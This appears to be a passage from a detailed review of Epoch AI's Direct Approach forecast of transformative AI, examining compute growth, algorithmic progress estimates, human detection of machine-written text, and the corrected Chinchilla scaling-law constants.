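Chips have also stayed close to the forecast. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers had paid for them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, compared with about 66% for the two hardware rates in the central case. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the trend depends heavily on one generation of chips. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, so it excludes gains from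 switching to less precise numbers. The model counts those gains as specialisation, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.

One reader of Barnett's post expected the fall in hardware costs to slow sharply by the end of the decade, because manufacturers were struggling to shrink transistors further. There is little sign of a slowdown yet, though more chips are due before the decade ends.

Spending and hardware together determine the physical compute of the largest training run. The model's current central rates give growth of 4.9-fold a year, up from 2.7-fold under the earlier ones. The current figure is close to the growth Epoch AI measures for frontier language models since 2020, which is about fivefold a year with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

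Forecasters outside Epoch expected spending to grow much more slowly. In the XPT tournament, which closed in October 2022, the superforecasters' range for annual growth in spending was 6.4% to 11%, and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. Putting the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithms into the 2023 version of the model moved its median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' figures moved it to 2052. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. Some forecasters had argued that the cost of the largest runs had not risen for several years, or that companies would soon realize that spending so much was unwise. Spending actually grew by around 250% a year, so the later medians are irrelevant as forecasts, but they show how much the date depends on spending.

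Fivefold annual growth probably cannot continue for long. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* thought that it had probably already slowed a little and would slow further within two years, because the data centres now needed take so long to build. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, the largest run's share of the new supply would double every year, so a share of 1% would reach 100% within seven years. The model limits spending only as a share of world product, but the supply of chips could limit growth sooner.

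The low end of that share, however, looks too strict. It would have capped spending on a single run at about $16 billion in 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That figure covers all of the company's compute, including running its models for customers, but five months of spending at that rate would pay for a $16 billion run.

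### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure, and the model's central rate of 1.8-fold a year looks low. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found an eight-month halving time for language models, which amounts to 2.8-fold a year. That is slightly faster than in computer vision, although the staff had expected it to be slower.

Most newer estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests. Its main method found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell sixfold a year, and another method gave 20-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several levels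 of ability, and found that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these estimates in 2026 and gave a guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Its author, who had also worked on the 2024 study, said his answer might change from day to day. The figure covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

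At the other end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023 one innovation at a time and estimated a 2.1-fold gain per year.

The table shows when the central case would reach 10^32 FLOP under each of these rates, if physical compute grew fivefold a year from 2023.

| Source of the rate | Algorithmic gain per year | 10^32 reached |
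|---|---|---|
| No further progress | None | 2032 |
| Epoch's interactive model | 1.8-fold | 2030 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2029 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 2029 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2027 |
| Epoch's 2026 review | 10-fold | 2027 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2026 |

Some of this spread is noise. Few developers disclose how much compute they use, so a trend line may be fitted to only a handful of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a fivefold efficiency gain per month, or about 240 million-fold (5^12) per year. Statistical models avoid such results by making assumptions, which can be wrong. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker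 Whitfill pointed out that they don't, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, close to the figure from the 2024 study. But it calculated this from the price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Its figure therefore measures gains in the efficiency of running models, while the Direct Approach requires a figure for training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, questions whether the well-known estimates of around threefold or fourfold measure the same thing.

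The disagreement over data matters most for a forecast that starts from loss. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers have mainly learned to choose, clean and generate better training text. For example, the older model Llama 2 probably contains more information than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the changing style of internet spam, which nobody thinks worth testing. A model trained on carefully selected text can therefore be far more capable while predicting ordinary web pages no better, or even worse. Estimates based on benchmarks capture its gains in full, but those gains don't bring it any closer to a loss threshold on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

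Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. Distillation makes matching an existing model take much less compute, which raises any estimate based on the compute needed to reach a fixed level. But the larger model must already exist, so distillation does much less to bring forward the date when a model first reaches a new level.

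Gundlach and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that the size of an efficiency gain can depend on scale. They removed individual improvements from small transformers and found that, together, the ones they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Most of the historical gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, whose advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated that, at the amount of compute used in 2023, this change reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gave another 3.7-fold reduction, and everything else gave 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

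If they are right, the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the model used as a baseline. A series of ever larger models that use only some of their parameters on each token becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. The Direct Approach states its compute requirement in terms of 2022 transformers, which already had the two largest gains, so a historical rate that includes those gains is too fast for projecting forward from 2022.

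Their evidence is thin for such a large conclusion. The biggest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. They also ran no experiments on data and covered no innovations after 2023. The 2026 review points out that models kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, an improvement that better data can explain but scale-dependent gains cannot.

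The lower estimates in the table are the most relevant to the year in which a model reaches the loss threshold, and they put the central case at 2029 or 2030. The higher estimates matter because the threshold is only an upper bound. Better data, or better training after the prediction stage, might produce transformative AI while its loss on web text is still well above the threshold.

If gains do depend on scale, Epoch was also wrong to treat the three factors as independent. In its model, algorithms keep improving at full speed when spending reaches its ceiling around 2030. But if new algorithms need larger training runs to produce gains, algorithmic progress would slow at the same time, and any compute requirement not yet met would take longer to reach than the model predicts.

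## How far does the median year move when the threshold changes?

The median year depends on how many orders of magnitude of effective compute remain before the threshold is reached, and on how fast effective compute grows. In 2024, Convergence Analysis varied the threshold in Epoch's interactive model by changing the slowdown factor and the required length of text. With the default settings, the median year was 2033.

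For the first test, Convergence Analysis changed the 80% range of the slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100. This removed most of the slow judges, hardly changed the fast end, and moved the median to 2039. A range of 2–5, for judges almost as quick as the ideal one, gave 2076. Raising both ends of the range for text length tenfold gave 2057. Convergence Analysis compared this to asking for ten scientific papers instead of one, but the middle of Epoch's default range is already nearly four papers, so the new middle was nearly forty.

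Changes in the other direction did much less. The earliest median that any setting of these two inputs produced was 2025.

### From a threshold to orders of magnitude

Under the published Chinchilla law, required compute grows as (k/S)^6.51, where k is the length of text and S the slowdown factor. In logarithms to base 10,

change in log compute = 6.51 × (change in log k − change in log S)

Epoch's 5/7 reduction for the upper bound lowers the multiplier to 4.65. Changing the slowdown range from the default to 5–100 lowers its middle from 53 to 22, or by 0.38 orders of magnitude. This raises the typical requirement by 0.38 × 4.65, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude. The next table repeats this calculation for the other tests. The figures are approximate because some tests changed the width of the range as well as its middle.

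| Setting | Middle slowdown factor | Middle length (tokens) | Rise in requirement (orders of magnitude) | Median year | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53 | 21,000 | – | 2033 | – |
| Slowdown 5–100 | 22 | 21,000 | 1.8 | 2039 | 3.4 |
| Ten times the text | 53 | 210,000 | 4.7 | 2057 | 5.2 |
| Slowdown 2–5 | 3.2 | 21,000 | 5.7 | 2076 | 7.5 |

The last order of magnitude delays the median year far more than the first. Going from the third row to the fourth adds only about one order of magnitude but moves the median 19 years later.

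### Why a higher threshold can cost decades

In the central case, growth in effective compute slows in stages after 2030 and almost stops by 2046. Effective compute reaches the typical requirements for the four rows of the table in about 2030, 2034, 2042 and 2046.

The medians Convergence Analysis found are further apart than those dates because the ceilings vary from one simulation to the next. A simulation with an algorithmic ceiling near the bottom of Epoch's range levels off about three orders of magnitude below the central case and never reaches the higher thresholds. The median includes these simulations. If 40% of simulations never reach a threshold, the median is the year by which five sixths of the others have reached it, which is late even when most of them reach it early.

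The default forecast's cumulative probability curve has a long flat stretch. It rises from 42% to 50% between 2030 and 2033, but only from 71% to 79% between 2050 and 2100. A higher threshold lowers the whole curve, and once the 50% mark falls on the flat part, a small change in probability moves the median by decades. If more than half of the simulations fail to reach the threshold by 2100, there is no median this century.

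Lowering the threshold can bring the date forward only a little. Requiring a tenth of the text would move the central case from 2030 to about 2025, whereas requiring ten times the text would move it to 2042. Lowering the threshold further makes almost no difference, because 10^25.4 FLOP was already available in 2023, when the simulation starts. Convergence Analysis attributed this limit to Epoch's update on the fact that transformative AI doesn't exist yet, which removes most of the probability below 10^25 FLOP. The update explains why the median cannot fall in the past, but even without it, compute grows so fast just after 2023 that those years would be hard to tell apart.

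None of the values that Convergence Analysis tried seemed wildly implausible to its researchers. In a later comment, Convergence Analysis used this to play down the two-decade gap between Epoch's median and Cotra's, since reasonable adjustments to Epoch's inputs could close it. This is true, but it makes the agreement between the two forecasts less impressive, because a model that can give 2039 or 2076 for defensible inputs will match many other forecasts.

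### Thresholds on a straight line

Barnett's 2021 forecast seemed much less sensitive to the threshold, since moving it between 0.4 and 0.8 bits per character changed his dates by only a few years.

Barnett's dates move only slightly when the threshold changes because he fitted a straight line through the record losses. If the record falls by 0.1 bits a year, a threshold 0.4 bits lower comes four years later, wherever on the line it lies. On a curve that approaches a floor, the extra compute needed for the same drop depends on how close the loss already is to the floor. Under the published Chinchilla law, cutting that gap from 0.25 to 0.20 nats multiplies the compute needed by about four, while cutting it from 0.06 to 0.01, also a drop of 0.05, multiplies it by more than 100,000. The small movements in Barnett's dates are therefore no evidence that the threshold matters little.

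How far the date moves also depends on the growth model. In a comment, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put Barnett's range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP into Davidson's takeoff model and got 2029 and 2044, or three years per order of magnitude. With higher software returns he got 2027 and 2033, or 1.2 years per order of magnitude. The two ends of the range correspond to lengths of text that differ by a factor of six. AI speeds up research in Davidson's model, so a developer still short of a high threshold keeps accelerating towards it, whereas in Epoch's model the same developer is running into ceilings. The exact threshold matters less to anyone who expects this feedback to be strong.

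### An experiment to measure the slowdown

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a word-by-word experiment in which the slowdown factor is the number of words practised volunteers need divided by the number an ideal judge needs. Repeating the experiment with other models and kinds of text would test whether the factor is constant, as the Direct Approach assumes.

The ideal judge's speed is hard to calculate because it depends on the KL divergence between human text and the model, and nobody knows the true probabilities of human text. The experimenter would have to rely on the fitted irreducible loss. The experimenter could instead ask volunteers to tell two language models apart, since both models' probabilities are known exactly, but people may look for different things when neither writer is human.

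An older experiment came close to the proposed design. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed people the first 16 tokens of a passage and asked whether a human or a machine had written it. They then kept doubling the length and asking again, up to 192 tokens. Half of the passages were web text and half came from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Crowdsourced raters were right about half the time even at full length. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group did better, and were right 71% of the time on text generated without excluding unlikely words, the only kind that the training loss describes.

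If a judge's log-odds are roughly normal, 71% accuracy after 192 tokens corresponds to 0.0032 nats of evidence per token. For a model this small, the size term of the Chinchilla law alone is 0.39 nats, so the students' slowdown factor would be at least roughly 120. Sampling error of a few percentage points in the accuracy could put that figure anywhere from about 70 to 250. The estimate also relies on a curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to other models and text.

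A factor of 120 is more than twice the middle of Epoch's range, yet it would make the central date less than two years earlier. A factor equally far below the middle would delay it by more.

Software did not come close to the ideal judge either. Ippolito and colleagues trained a classifier on about 250,000 generated passages and as many human ones, and it was right 79% of the time on the same kind of text. By the stopping formula, an ideal judge would need fewer than five tokens to reach 90% confidence. The classifier probably did worse because the ideal judge knows exactly how probable every human continuation is, as a perfect language model would. Much of the loss gap consists of knowledge that neither the students nor the classifier had.

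In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and stop when they thought a machine had taken over from the human author. The students picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. Those who received a detailed guide and earned course credit according to their score improved with practice, while those who got the same credit whatever they scored did not. The slowdown factor therefore depends partly on training and incentives, as Sempere suspected when he objected that people could learn to correct for it.

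Dugan and colleagues also included rounds in which the passage switched to an unrelated news article. Players averaged 2.75 points out of 5 on these, compared with 2.08 over all rounds. People who can overlook a change of subject are missing evidence altogether, which fits the attending-fraction model better than a model in which they give every word too little weight.

### Experts and everyone else

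The largest differences in recent studies are between judges. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. For each human article, a model wrote another with the same title and subtitle. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Five who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 4% of the human ones, with no training or feedback. Over five rounds with increasingly evasive models, the majority vote of these five was wrong on one article out of 300.

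For such judges, the models' k-performance must have been below about 1,300 tokens, the length of the longest articles, which is much shorter than a scientific paper. With a slowdown factor of 53, the published curve gives 600 tokens for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The result is compatible with Epoch's middle value, but also with a wide range of others.

The difference between the two groups is more informative. Given sampling error, the inexperienced readers' true accuracy could be as high as 59%. Even if it were, the experts would still have drawn around fifty times as much evidence from each token. A fiftyfold change in the slowdown factor corresponds to 11 orders of magnitude of compute before Epoch's reduction, so the choice of judge can matter about as much as anything else in the forecast.

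The inexperienced readers were misreading the text, so "slow" describes them poorly, and more text would not necessarily have helped them. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse was true. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5 against 4.4.

The experts relied heavily on the habits of particular models. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, and one noticed the names GPT-4o used, since 63% of its articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. One expert, who treated informality as a sign of a human author, caught at least 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles and of the Claude articles, but only 17% of those from OpenAI's o1-pro. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual giveaways, the same expert caught none. So an individual's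 slowdown factor can change greatly from one model to the next. Russell and colleagues made no claim about scientific papers, which are the texts Epoch cares about.

### When the judges prefer the machine

In a Turing test, the judge can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 people played in pairs. In each game, one person chatted for up to five minutes with the other and an AI system at once, then chose which was human. The games had a median of eight messages. When told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56%. Without the persona, they were chosen 36% and 38% of the time.

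No slowdown factor can produce a 73% win rate for the model, because even a slow judge moves towards the right answer, and these interrogators usually chose the wrong one. A second difficulty is that the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters or training loss, so a forecaster cannot calculate from the loss alone how long the model would pass for human.

The conversations did contain the evidence. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the same experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked out the human 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% for the original interrogators. Taken at face value, these figures mean that GPTZero extracted over a hundred times as much evidence as people did. But human accuracy was 69% without the persona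 and 40% with it, whereas GPTZero did about equally well in both cases. For the games without the persona, the ratio is about seven.

Hager and colleagues found that longer conversations did not make detection reliably easier for any of the judges, and people stayed near chance at most lengths. The Direct Approach assumes that evidence accumulates steadily. These results are weak evidence against that assumption, because the study had few examples of the longest conversations and the mix of models varied with length, but anyone measuring the slowdown factor would need to check it.

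Other recent studies mostly find that untrained people cannot do the task:

- *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine text. Models with as few as 7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o.
- *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 people, who were right 50–52% of the time about self-descriptions, and others in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%.
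- *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke of 63 university lecturers. They correctly identified 57% of machine-written and 64% of human-written academic excerpts.

The lecturers are the closest to Epoch's case, since they were judging academic prose. Their results would imply a very slow judge, and so a low compute requirement. But the study by Russell and colleagues suggests that knowing how models write matters more for this task than knowing the subject. The news result is also less encouraging for small models than it looks, because when readers are guessing, a better model cannot do any better than a worse one.

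All these studies tested finished systems, which developers had usually trained further after the prediction stage and given settings that control how they choose words. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that typical settings rule out 8–18% of the words and word pieces that human writers choose. This makes the text predictable enough for simple classifiers to detect, and relaxing the settings makes detection harder. A detection study therefore measures the combined effect of the model, its later training, its settings and its instructions, while the scaling law covers only the model itself.

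### Which judge should count?

Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time. Taken literally, that includes GPTZero or a better detector. The 2–5 range that gave a median of 2076 is therefore less extreme than it looks, although even good detectors may be far from ideal.

That reading makes the forecast depend on quirks that have nothing to do with science. A model could make a discovery and still be identifiable because it overuses the word "crucial". A judge who looked only for mistakes in the reasoning would measure scientific ability better. That judge would probably need much more text, which would make the slowdown factor larger and the date earlier. No study of who wrote a text measures how fast such a judge would be. Measuring that would require experts to check arguments and results, with the two authors' styles made as similar as possible.

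### Is one paper the right length?

Even with a better measurement of the slowdown factor, we would still not know the required length. Barnett and Besiroglu considered the length the larger uncertainty, because each task needs its own value and many of those values can be based on little except intuition. Epoch AI used a typical scientific paper as its anchor, but a paper reports months of work in a few thousand words and leaves out the failed attempts and most of the reasoning.

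Barnett argues that a finished paper can be used to judge the process that produced it. If a model reliably writes papers that experts judge to be good, and the results are neither fraudulent nor selectively analysed, then whatever produced them must have carried out the essential steps. This is reasonable, but it is an argument about quality, and the stopping formula is based on how often the model's words differ from a human's. One wrong step that ruins a paper may affect only a handful of its words.

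The compute requirement rises sharply if the threshold is based on the length of the whole research process instead of the paper. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of thought at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute. That makes 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens, which is some 2,000 times the length of the paper. With a slowdown factor of 53, the requirement rises from about 10^31 to 10^53 FLOP. Even with Epoch's reduction it is still 10^45 FLOP, which effective compute never approaches in the central case.

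This calculation is too strict, because no scientist does 1,000 hours of thinking without correcting anything. Researchers keep notes, rerun analyses and show drafts to colleagues, so they can catch an error from the second week before they finish. A more sensible length is the longest stretch of work that has to be right before it can be checked. In mathematics, where a computer can verify each step of a formal proof, that stretch might be much shorter than a paper, but it might be much longer for a year-long experiment that gives a result only at the end.

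One reader of Barnett's post thought the standard was too strict for a different reason. People take six or seven orders of magnitude longer to produce a new paper than a model takes to generate that much text, so a model that could write one on the first attempt would be extraordinarily powerful. A much weaker model that needed many attempts could still transform research if somebody could recognise the good ones. This argument favours setting the threshold at a shorter length of text.

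Others would require a longer text. Convergence Analysis suggested that a judge might reasonably want to read a larger body of work before accepting a model as a scientist's equal, and Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* used a standard of multiple papers as its example. Each doubling of the length multiplies the compute requirement by 91, or by about 25 after Epoch's reduction. While compute is growing tenfold a year, each doubling adds about a year and a half. By the early 2040s in the central case, when only specialised chips are still improving quickly, it would add more than a decade.

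## How far does the median year move when the loss curve is fitted differently?

All the compute requirements above use the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the Chinchilla law in 2022. In 2024, researchers at Epoch found these constants were wrong. Correcting them divides the requirement in the worked example by about 400 and moves the median year in Epoch's notebook from 2054 to 2044.

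### Reading data off a figure

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You wrote *Chinchilla Scaling*. Two of them had also written the Direct Approach, so they were checking one of their own inputs. The team did not have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a scatter plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. Each dot represents one trained model. Its position shows the model's size and training compute, and its colour shows the final loss. The plot was a vector graphic, so a script could read the coordinates and colours of 245 dots. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats.

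Five of the dots represent the models with the fewest training tokens for their size, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. The Epoch researchers dropped these five and fitted the Chinchilla law to the other 240, following the original procedure. They also reported a fit with all 245. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Refit | Refit with the five outliers |
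|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The new values of E and β differ from the old ones by far more than chance would explain. The differences in A, B and α are not statistically significant.

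Rounding caused most of the misfit. The original paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. The law's data term is a constant divided by the number of tokens to the power β, so rounding β down increases that term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. Even with the missing digits restored, the new constants fit clearly better.

The rest came from the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them. The average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so further improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold and it stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

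Early stopping also explains some implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. The refit, which used 240 runs, gave an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about fifty times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, about 600,000 in total. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. They estimated the interval by refitting the curve to random resamples of their data, but each fit stopped near its starting point, so the results were nearly identical.

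Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods also support the refit. At Chinchilla's scale, those methods recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The new constants also recommend about 20, while the original constants recommend about 70.

### What the correction does to the forecast

In its summary of *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch lists its own upper bound on the compute needed to replace human researchers as one of the results that relied on the faulty constants. Epoch did not publish a corrected forecast with the replication. Convergence Analysis copied Epoch's notebook and ran it with each set of constants.

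| Constants in the notebook | Median year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 83% | 10^36 |
| Refit | 2044 | 19% | 62% | 89% | 10^34 |
| Refit with the outliers | 2040 | 24% | 69% | 91% | 10^33 |

The better-fitting curve moves the forecast earlier, which Convergence Analysis found worrying. These medians don't replace the interactive model's 2033 estimate, but Convergence Analysis expected a similar shift in that model.

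The worked example shows where the change comes from. It requires a loss gap of 0.00444 nats. With the refitted constants, the best division of compute between parameters and tokens gives

smallest loss gap = 1,968 × (C/6)^(−0.178)

where the published constants gave 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154). The same steps as before, with a power of 5.61 instead of 6.51, give a requirement of 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP. This is 2.6 orders of magnitude below the original 1.1 × 10^35.

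A little over half of the fall in required compute comes from the exponent. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the gap between the loss and E is 0.157 nats in the refit instead of 0.240, because the refitted E is higher. Shrinking the gap from 0.157 to 0.00444 would take another 10.1 orders of magnitude of compute at the old exponent, but only 8.7 at the new one. The new exponent therefore reduces the requirement by 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the smaller starting gap accounts for the other 1.2. The exponent matters more for stricter thresholds, because the gap has to shrink more to reach them.

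The new exponent also makes the forecast less sensitive to the threshold. Doubling the required length of text multiplies the compute by 49 instead of 91. Epoch's uncertainty about the length and the slowdown factor now gives an 80% range of compute requirements that spans between 15 and 16 orders of magnitude, down from 18.

Other fitting choices matter almost as much as the correction. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the law to 217 of the Chinchilla runs in several ways. Minimising the squared errors gave an E of 1.905, while a method that puts less weight on outliers gave 1.827. The next table repeats the worked example with these constants. The last column shows the year in which the central case of Epoch's interactive model would reach the requirement, after Epoch's 5/7 reduction for the upper bound.

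| Fit | E | Requirement (FLOP) | Central year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.1 × 10^35 | 2030 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 5.9 × 10^34 | 2030 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 1.82 | 2.8 × 10^32 | 2028 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, with the outliers | 1.89 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 2027 |
| Czech and colleagues, less weight on outliers | 1.83 | 1.8 × 10^32 | 2028 |
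| Czech and colleagues, squared errors | 1.91 | 7 × 10^30 | 2027 |

Although the compute requirement varies by a factor of more than 10,000, the central year moves by only about three years, because effective compute in the model grows roughly ninefold a year before 2030. The notebook's median moved much further because it falls in later decades, when compute grows more slowly.

Czech and colleagues mainly study a bias in a different method, which Hoffmann and colleagues also used and several large developers have since adopted. The method is to train models of different sizes at a fixed compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses and take the size at its lowest point as the best. Because the true curve is not a parabola, this estimate of the best size is slightly wrong even when the data contain no noise. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that this error and uneven sampling together wasted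 6.5% of the training compute. A developer who made the same mistake would need slightly more compute to reach any threshold, but 6.5% is trivial here, and the Direct Approach does not use the parabola method.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they often leave out details needed to reproduce their results. Its own fits showed that fitting choices can change the law substantially, but there is no reason to expect these choices to consistently raise or lower the compute requirement.

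### A target smaller than the error in E

The target gap between a model's loss and the floor, E, is 0.0044 nats in the example and 0.017 for a single scientific paper. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, several times larger than the example's gap. Even a forecaster who measured a model's loss perfectly would therefore not know whether the model had reached the threshold.

Suppose the true entropy of the text were 0.03 nats above the fitted E, and the loss followed the fitted curve until it got there. A model would then reach the threshold at a loss 0.034 nats above E, which takes only about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the entropy were 0.03 nats below E and the loss leveled off at E, no amount of compute would be enough to reach the threshold.

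Refitting the whole curve gives less extreme results, because the other constants adjust when E changes. Judging by the table, raising E by 0.03 lowers the requirement by roughly half an order of magnitude. This small shift is reassuring only if the formula stays accurate far beyond the data. Most of the reconstructed runs used less than 10^21 FLOP, so even the refitted requirement is more than eleven orders of magnitude larger than the compute they used.

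Nobody has tested the formula over anything close to that range. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison found that it predicted losses well for runs with up to about 20 times as much compute as the largest run they had fitted. From 100 times upwards, its predictions quickly got worse, both on their own models and on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. Their alternative, which treats training as a noisy descent towards a minimum, kept working up to about 4,000 times, but that is still less than four of the eleven orders of magnitude.

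### Other shapes for the curve

The Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for data, so the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two collections of training runs and found that it was false. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate improvements would suggest. They proposed a law with one extra constant, k:

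L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45.

On their own collection of 134 runs, the new law predicted the losses of three much larger models with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla law. On Farseer, a published collection of 404 runs, the new law was much better at predicting moderately larger runs but hardly better for the largest (an error of 2.3% against 2.5%). *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the new form extrapolated better to a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

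The new law also lowers the estimated floor, E, from 1.75 to 1.14 on Videau and colleagues' own runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. They don't conclude that the floor on Farseer is close to zero. When k is below 1, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks more slowly at large scale, so a curve that seems to be levelling off might be approaching a high floor quickly or a low one slowly. None of their runs was large enough to distinguish the two, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor.

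The Direct Approach needs that division. Assuming the losses are in nats per token, the Chinchilla law fitted to their own runs gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP for the worked example, while the new law fitted to the same runs gives roughly 10^44. Even after Epoch's reduction, the second figure is slightly more than effective compute reaches this century in the central case. The change would be smaller for the original Chinchilla data, where the fitted k was much closer to 1 and the two laws predicted about equally well.

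A more accurate law would not solve the problem by itself. An average error of 0.7% is about 0.015 nats at these models' losses, more than three times the target gap.

Fits to computer code show the same ambiguity. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 runs. The Chinchilla law had an average error of 1.03% and an irreducible loss of 0.22, while a more flexible formula had an average error of 0.82% and an irreducible loss of zero. The better-fitting formula again treats more of the loss as reducible, so it would raise the requirement. Gundlach and colleagues also list the choice of irreducible loss among the main uncertainties in their extrapolations.

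The replication's corrected constants raise E and make the forecast earlier, while the newer formulas, which let model size and data interact, lower E and make the forecast later, possibly by a much larger amount.

### Is E the entropy of text?

Even a perfectly fitted E might not be the entropy of text, as the commenter on Barnett's post objected. Barnett replied that the two should match for a rich enough class of models, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this reply. If more parameters and data drive the KL divergence to zero, the remaining loss is the entropy. For a particular architecture, however, the divergence may not go to zero. If it stops above 0.0044 nats, that architecture never reaches the threshold in the example.

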